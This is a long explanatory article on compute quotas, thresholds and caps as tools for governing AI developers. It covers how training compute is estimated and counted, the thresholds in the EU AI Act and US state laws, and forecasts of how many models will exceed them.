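# Compute quotas on AI developers: how limits on processing power work as a governance tool, before and after AGI

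## What a compute quota is, and why regulators count processing power

A compute quota is a limit on how much processing power ("compute") an AI developer may use over a set period, either in total or for one purpose. Larsen and Dean proposed one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Companies would use at most 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting such a limit in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, though they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

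### Units and activities

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats "compute" as an umbrella term whose meaning depends on context. People use it for both chips and the calculations they perform. Each has its own unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and it measures an amount of computation, such as the total that went into one model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

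Chips also differ in speed, so analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is the Nvidia processor that AI companies used most widely in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

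Developers use compute for several activities, and quotas are difficult mostly because these activities are hard to tell apart. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the developer's own staff, tests and coding agents. Capabilities research covers any training, experiments, data preparation and internal inference meant to produce a more capable model. Larsen and Dean include all work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, and they concede that no crisp definition exists. In their hypothetical example of a disclosure, capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19 percent.

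### One training run, worked through

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s. (The H100's specification, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers; on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, it manages roughly half that.) No cluster runs at its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, so assume that this one achieves 40 percent. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. Then:

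100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The 40 percent is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. At 30 percent the total would be 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50 percent it would be 3.9 × 10^26. Someone who knows only the number of chips, their type and the dates can therefore bound the size of a training run fairly well without seeing the code, which is a large part of why compute appeals to regulators.

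### Threshold, cap and quota

The same run shows how three kinds of rule differ, which public discussion often blurs.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties begin. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, give 10^26 operations of training compute as an example. The run above would pass that threshold after about 29 days. The developer could continue training but would have to meet whatever duties the law imposes, perhaps a report or a safety test.

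A compute cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed. Some treaty proposals would set one by banning training runs above a fixed size. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to stop on day 29 or not begin the run at all.

A compute quota limits how much compute a named party can use over a given period. The limit can be an absolute amount or a share of that party's compute, as in Larsen and Dean's 15 percent. Under a quota, the 90-day run can go ahead at full size if it fits within the company's allowance, but the company can't use those chip-hours for other capabilities research. A quota therefore forces the company to choose between projects, which a threshold never does and a cap on single runs does only clumsily.

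Most of the numbers now in AI law are thresholds. Very few rules have ever limited how much computing anyone can do, and experience with thresholds is weak evidence about how quotas would work.

### Why compute

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues, who also worked on the paper, call suspicion about this healthy. The argument has still become the standard case for compute governance, though some parts of it have held up better than others.

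Training an advanced model is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a building that needs a great deal of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. The physical footprint has grown since then, which makes a frontier-scale cluster harder to hide than it was in 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. But Sastry and colleagues also caution that an operator might build underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Knowing about the building therefore gives a regulator much of what it needs to enforce a threshold on very large training runs, but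 far less of what it needs to enforce a quota on capabilities research, which depends on what the chips are being used for.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object. Whoever holds it can disconnect a user, and while one developer is using it, another cannot. Neither is true of a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so a regulator could reach most of the chips through those companies. But renting also makes limits harder to enforce across borders. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, recounts accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI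 trained partly on restricted US chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If they are true, Moonshot was able to use chips it was not allowed to buy.

The claim that compute is easy to quantify has weakened most. Counting chips and reading their specifications is still simple, certainly compared with measuring researchers' talent, but peak FLOP/s tracks useful work less and less well, above all for inference. Epoch AI's Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. The gap comes from memory, the connections between chips and support for lower-precision arithmetic, none of which peak speed captures. According to a Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch's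 model gives one Nvidia GB300 eight times the inference capacity of an H200, a far larger advantage than the two chips' peak speeds suggest. Epoch's index is also imperfect, since the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput in a check on one real model. A quota in H100-equivalents would therefore be countable, but a company could do much more under the same quota by replacing its chips.

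In 2024, TSMC made the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that TSMC still assembles most of the most advanced chips, in Taiwan. Supply also remains slow to respond to demand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* in August 2026 that the company could sell much more than it can make. Chip design is less concentrated than manufacturing, since Google and Amazon design their own chips. Bug.hr's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian trade-press report on Epoch's data, puts Nvidia's share of total AI compute at a little over 60 percent, but that figure covers all AI chips and is not directly comparable with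 the older 90 percent.

China is the real exception. The newsletter AI Central's *Unforeseen Consequences* (2026) reports that Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR chip in March 2026 and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from roughly 95 percent to zero. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic firms will provide 86 percent of China's AI chips by 2030. The newsletter is a secondary source, but if the forecast is even roughly right, a regime that relies on TSMC and Nvidia as chokepoints will cover only one of two supply chains.

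A more basic problem, which no property of the hardware can fix, is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute that any given ability requires. Heim and colleagues accept that this makes the ability harder to detect and to withhold, but they argue that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving performance. That seems right for general-purpose frontier models, but it does not help with narrow ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. The cluster in the worked example could perform 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes.

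### Who uses the world's AI compute

Chip sellers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, the article's best guess is that about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay, or about 12 million with a six-month delay. Understanding AI cites an Epoch estimate that over 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

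The leading developers use less of this than many people assume. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
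| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million chips running (about half, if only 12 million were). The rest probably goes to smaller developers, openly available models, and uses such as recommendation systems and image generation. A quota on these five companies would therefore leave much of the world's AI compute uncovered, though this may not last. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, giving them about 80 percent within five years.

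The estimates also have wide ranges. OpenAI disclosed its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimated its number of chips from that. Google does not say how much of its computing power DeepMind uses, and the top of the estimated range for DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom. This is about as precise as outsiders can be unless companies are required to disclose their computing power, and it is much too imprecise to enforce a limit of 15 percent.

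These figures are for compute used, which can differ a lot from compute owned. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but rented much of it out. In 2026 xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed to rent out its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. A quota on a developer therefore has to count the compute it uses, whoever owns the chips.

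These totals are also going out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Even at the slower rate of 2.6 times a year that Li measured, the stock of chips sold would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 (simple arithmetic, not an Epoch estimate). As the stock grows, a quota set as a fixed amount becomes a smaller fraction of it each year, while a quota set as a share grows with it.

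### What changes after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Quota proposals tend to use a narrower marker, the point at which AI systems do most of the work of developing better AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from August 2026, models limits that start at the full automation of software engineering, which it calls Automated Coder.

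Before that point, progress depends on human researchers and on the chips used to test their ideas, and a compute limit restricts only the chips. Sastry and colleagues rate talent as the least quantifiable input to AI, and they note that civil liberties rightly restrict how far a state may control it. Once AI systems do the research, a company that wants more researchers runs more copies of a model, and each copy occupies chips. Research labour becomes internal inference, which a regulator can in principle count in the same units as other uses of compute, so a compute limit can restrict it too.

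It also makes limits on single training runs look badly aimed. Even in 2024, Epoch estimates, most of OpenAI's research compute went to research and experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running for a year at the same 40 percent utilisation, would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for some 220 training runs that each stop just short of 10^26. Half of the fleet, roughly the share that OpenAI gave to research and training in 2025, would still allow 110. A hundred thousand chips running AI researchers for 90 days would use as much compute as the worked example, but a rule based only on the size of training runs would not cover any of it, because none of those runs would be large.

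This is why several recent proposals target the total. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends a hard cap on all the compute a company puts into research and development, a progressive tax below it, and a cap on individual training runs only as a backstop against evasion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes incentives to move resources out of automated AI research, for instance into serving customers and building applications, if that research crosses a threshold of severe risk. The AI Futures Project's August plan would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities.

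Regulating a developer's total compute requires someone to sort that compute by use. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is easy to notice and has a start and an end. But an AI agent that writes code for a paying customer and one that writes code for the developer's next model may be the same model on the same type of chip, and counting operations does not distinguish the two uses.

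## How compute is counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run from details of the model or of the hardware used to train it. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) compares the results of the two methods for 23 models. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and its recommendations are not Commission policy.

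### Two estimates of one model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense transformer, the standard design, uses every parameter on every token, and each use takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

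training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so developers count only those. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is accurate to within 7% here.

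The hardware method is the one used in the worked example of the previous section:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Meta used 16,384 H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that they ran for 75 days at 40 percent utilisation:

16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6,480,000 s ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results are close, but this proves little because the 75 days and the 40 percent are assumptions. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation at 20 to 60 percent and typical frontier runs at two to four months. An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips could therefore justify any estimate from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, a sixfold range. Meta knows its own dates and utilisation, so it can estimate the total far more accurately. For the 23 models whose developers disclosed enough information for both methods,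 the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable scatter.

An example in the European Commission's annex shows why it is worth using both formulas. A language model with one billion parameters used 370,000 hours of H100 time. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the other formula, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either 50 percent is much too high or many of those hours went on something other than ordinary training.

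Erben and colleagues would make developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean. (Their annex says harmonic mean, but the difference is trivial when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4.) If they had to choose one, they would take the hardware method, because it is simple and doesn't require a company to reveal its model's design or dataset size. The method has a serious drawback for quotas, because it counts everything that ran on a set of chips and can't separate the compute used by each technique unless the company runs each activity on separate hardware.

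### What belongs in the total

Before applying either formula, someone must decide which computations were part of making the model. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP of "cumulative" training compute, which the European Commission reads as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

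| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Count generating it, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Leave out generating it if other models could reuse the data |
| Reinforcement learning | No separate rule | Count generating the attempts and training on them |
| Distillation from a larger model | Leave out the larger model's training | Leave out the larger model's training, but count running it to give feedback specific to the smaller one |
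| Fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Merged models | Count the training behind all the combined weights | Count any shared base once and add each model's own training |
| Auxiliary models | Leave out their training | Count running them for model-specific feedback, and their training only if the two models train each other |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Leave out | Leave out |

**Synthetic data** is material that one model generates for another to learn from. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues object that synthetic data are reusable, like any other dataset, and that nobody can reliably tell whether a purchased dataset is synthetic. They also admit that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the things to count. The Commission's reading fits the law better,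 but it leaves a loophole, because a developer that publishes its synthetic data no longer has to count the compute used to generate it.

Generating synthetic training data can take more compute than training on it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project to train small models entirely on synthetic text. Of about 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), 10,804 went to generating text and 4,936 to training. The total omits the calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that helped prepare the data, because those ran on Google's chips.

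**Reinforcement learning** has a model attempt tasks and learn from the rewards. Both the attempts and the training on them use compute, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes both in its estimates. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues, so counting only the training would miss 99.8 percent of the total. The Commission's rule on synthetic data presumably covers such attempts, because they are unpublished data that a model produced and then learned from, but the guidelines would be better if they made this explicit. The compute involved is no longer negligible, since DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent of its R1 model's compute on the stage after pre-training, mostly to improve the model's reasoning.

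**Distillation** trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Researchers already count compute in ways that make the student's total look smaller. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16.42 GPU-hours to train a student by one method and 36.88 by another, but neither figure includes preparing the teacher.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model. If the original developer does it, the compute counts toward the model's total. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the AI Act's threshold for a whole model.

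Counting rules disagree most sharply about **merged models**. Suppose ten models are trained separately, each with 10^25 FLOP, and then combined into one mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission's rule counts the total, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues make an exception for this kind of merger and count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they think that combining models adds little ability. They concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that anyone does. Developers have little reason to do this while the only consequence of a higher count is a reporting duty, but a hard cap would give them one.

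**Auxiliary models**, such as reward models that score another model's answers, matter less for now. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the compute for running a reference copy of the model. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama.

**Failed and exploratory runs** are not counted under either set of rules. Leaving them out makes sense when the aim is to rate a finished model, but it would defeat the purpose of a quota on capabilities research, which is meant mostly to limit experiments. In *It's All Training*, producing the final dataset took only 38 percent of the GPU-hours, and exploratory development took the rest. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists only about 1,000 of its original study's 48,000 GPU-hours as failed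 runs, calibration and pilots. The difference is mostly in labelling, because the second paper's product is a set of experiments, which therefore count as output.

The exclusion may also stop applying once AI systems do the research. The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. If an AI agent runs an experiment and uses the result to change the next training run, no human has learnt the lesson. On a literal reading, the developer would have to count the experiment's compute, and probably count it again for every later model that benefited.

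### The compute causal graph

In the appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, instead starts from a single output of a model and works backwards. Every earlier computation that could have changed the output is part of its "compute causal graph", and doubtful cases are included. The graph covers training and data preparation, and also the compute the model uses while answering, which the EU's count of training compute leaves out. If another AI model produced some of the inputs, the graph extends back through that model too, and it stops only where a human has significantly changed the input.

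Distillation is a good test of a rule for counting compute. Suppose that Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of text, which its developer keeps private, and a student model with 8 billion parameters trains on that text once. Training the student takes six operations per parameter per token, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Llama itself took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

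| Counting rule | Includes | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| European Commission | Also writing the text | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human | Also training Llama | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

For the same student, the largest total is about 800 times the smallest. (If the teacher instead scored the student's choices token by token, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher.) Aguirre's rule is the only one of the three that puts the student above 10^25. This is a major advantage for a cap on dangerous models, because a developer can't train a huge model, distil it and present the student as having taken little compute.

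But the graph doesn't measure how much computing anyone has done. If a developer distils ten student models from Llama, each student's total includes the same 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the ten totals add up to about ten times the operations that took place. A quota for a set period has to count each operation once, in the month when a chip performed it. Aguirre's definition suits limits on the computing a model may draw on, but it would be a mistake to base a yearly allowance on it.

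It is also hard to apply in full. Web text now includes a lot of AI output, and nobody can trace which model wrote which page. The Commission exempts public synthetic data for roughly this reason. A developer that rents a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it. Keep the Future Human leaves out trial models only if a human chose to discard them, so if an AI system picks the best of a thousand trials, all thousand seem to belong in the graph.

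### Different chips and number formats

How many H100-equivalents a chip counts for depends on the number format. The European Commission assumes that Nvidia's older A100 performs about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so ten thousand A100s count as about 3,000 H100-equivalents. But the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, while the H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A regulator who compared each chip's fastest floating-point mode for training would therefore count the same A100s as only about 1,500 H100-equivalents.

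The number format affects the operation count even when the chips are identical. Over 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 1.0 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, or 2.1 × 10^25 at 8 bits. Both runs use 300,000 H100-days of chip time.

The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and Erben and colleagues agree, because they find that models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in ability. If so, a limit in operations stays tied to what the training yields, while a limit in chips lets a developer nearly double its training by switching formats. (US export rules multiply a chip's speed by the bit length, so the H100 scores about the same either way.)

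Erben and colleagues don't hold to this consistently. For BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations, they suggest the 6 in the training formula might fall to 0.16. They derive this from the energy each operation uses, not the number of operations. A developer that persuaded a regulator to accept the lower figure could do 38 times as much training under the same cap.

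Counting chip time avoids arguments about precision, but it treats a busy chip and a half-idle one alike. In *RODS* (2026), a system that generates training data while a model learns, data generation and training each ran on eight A100s for the same period. They used equal GPU-hours, but data generation performed fewer operations. Under a quota on shares of compute, data generation would count as half of the total if the regulator measured GPU-hours, and less than half if it measured operations.

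### How much error each rule can bear

The European Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is generous but harmless for a reporting duty. Llama 3.1 405B is almost four times over the EU threshold, so even a twofold error would not change its status. A model close to the threshold might be misclassified, and the result would be some unnecessary paperwork or a missing notification. For the same reason, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20 percent of the total.

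A cap is different because developers have a reason to use nearly all of it. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a 30 percent margin of error, a company could report exactly 10^26 in good faith and have used 1.3 × 10^26. To be sure nobody exceeded the cap, a regulator would have to stop everyone at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^25, and companies that measure accurately would lose almost a quarter of their allowance. Letting companies choose their counting method makes this worse, because the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average and a company near the limit will naturally prefer the lower one.

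Some of these errors cancel when a quota is set on shares of compute. A company that overstates utilisation by the same factor on all its chips still reports the right percentages, and if compute is counted in chip time, utilisation isn't needed. An auditor can also check that the declared uses add up to the company's total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing them with a total inferred from physical measurements such as power draw.

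A share quota can fail badly if jobs are put in the wrong category, even when the totals are added up correctly. For example, a company might spend 30 percent of its chip time on capabilities research, twice the 15 percent that Larsen and Dean would allow. Of that research time, 62 percent might go to exploratory runs, as in *It's All Training*. If the company may leave those runs out, as the EU rules for rating models do, it would report 11.4 percent and comply with the quota.

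## Compute thresholds in AI law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first major rule to tie an AI developer's duties to an amount of compute. Most later laws used the same threshold, 10^26 operations. Under all of these rules, exceeding the threshold triggers duties but is not prohibited.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other test | Main duties | Status at the end of 2026 |
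|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU) | 10^25 | The Commission can designate models below the line | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
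| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53 | Signed, takes effect January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 10^26 | Further criteria set by the ministry | Manage risks over the system's life | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |

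### The 10^26 line

When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached its threshold. Training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the threshold as marking training runs larger than any yet carried out. Companies planning such a run had to tell the Commerce Department and share their safety test results. They also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, the size of the cluster in the first worked example.

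The cluster rule counted hardware instead of models, so it came closer than anything else in the table to the inventory a quota regulator would need. Belfield hoped such reports would grow into regular usage reports and inspections. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department finalised a regulation to make the reporting quarterly.

Critics of California's SB 1047 complained that a fixed compute threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as compute got cheaper, so a late amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million in compute to train (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Some models would soon have met the compute test but not the cost test. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations at 16 bits take about 69 million chip-hours on an H100 cluster, which comes to $139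 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The same number of operations at 8 bits would take about half as long and cost about $70 million, so the model would have fallen outside the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because a test of size would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1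 million per violation.

The revenue test spares start-ups, as intended, but it would work badly in a law meant to restrain AI research. An independent company that sold nothing and used all its chips to build better models would escape the heavier duties because it had little revenue, while a company that cut its research to serve more customers would still face them.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's SB 53. One difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

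Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. OpenAI groups it with the California and New York laws in a blueprint for federal legislation, published in June 2026, and wants Congress to adopt what the three laws have in common and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts that this would be simple, because the existing state laws, voluntary commitments and EU code don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. She adds that if Congress overrode the states before federal evaluation methods existed, working state laws would disappear with nothing functional to replace them.

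South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 floating-point operations. The decree also lets the science ministry apply further criteria, so exceeding the threshold isn't enough by itself to trigger the rules tied to it. The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial next to the cost of any training run that could reach the threshold.

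The American federal proposals of 2026 put less weight on compute. OpenAI's blueprint would require a government body to evaluate frontier models before release, but it doesn't define which models or developers count as frontier. Khan notes that whether the plan protects small companies or entrenches large ones depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance. The evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, appeared in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Both companies' plans rely on testing finished models and would do little about the compute a company uses before a model is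 finished.

### How the EU threshold works

The EU uses two compute thresholds. A model that can do many different tasks counts as "general-purpose" if its training used at least about 10^23 FLOP, and its provider must document it and respect copyright. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a specialised model for weather forecasting or transcription does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training used. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, which the cluster in the worked example would reach in less than three days.

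The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. A company usually knows before training starts that it will cross the threshold, so Erben and colleagues would have it notify the Commission when it commits resources to the main training run.

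When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply, and the provider can ask for a new assessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* puts the panel at 60 independent experts. The criteria for designation include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. These procedures let the EU exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes and add models that it wrongly misses, which California's law does not allow.

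A company that modifies someone else's model often can't apply the one-third test for becoming a provider, because it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. In that case, the Commission's guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company modifying such a model may therefore become a provider after using a quarter as much compute as one modifying Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is public.

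The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act requires it to do so when needed to keep up with the technology, but it has moved slowly. In August 2025, MLex reported that the Commission would soon tell member states how it planned to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted the number raised to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

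The choice of threshold strongly affects which developers are covered. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, up to mid-2025, that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It estimates that only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, took more than 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 would have exempted every European model on the list, including France's Mistral Large 2, at about 2.1 × 10^25.

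### How many models cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They then assumed that training released models would take 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

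The analysis next divided this training compute among AI models of different sizes. The split was steady from 2017 to 2023, with models within a factor of ten of the year's largest taking about 90 percent of training compute and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest taking about 9 percent. The size of the largest training run is uncertain, so the analysis varied that run's share of all training compute from about 5 to 50 percent across 1,000 simulations and counted the results.

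| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These are medians of the running total, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. They overstate how much the EU will have to supervise because some of the models will never reach the European market, but they also understate it because companies that modify models can become providers.

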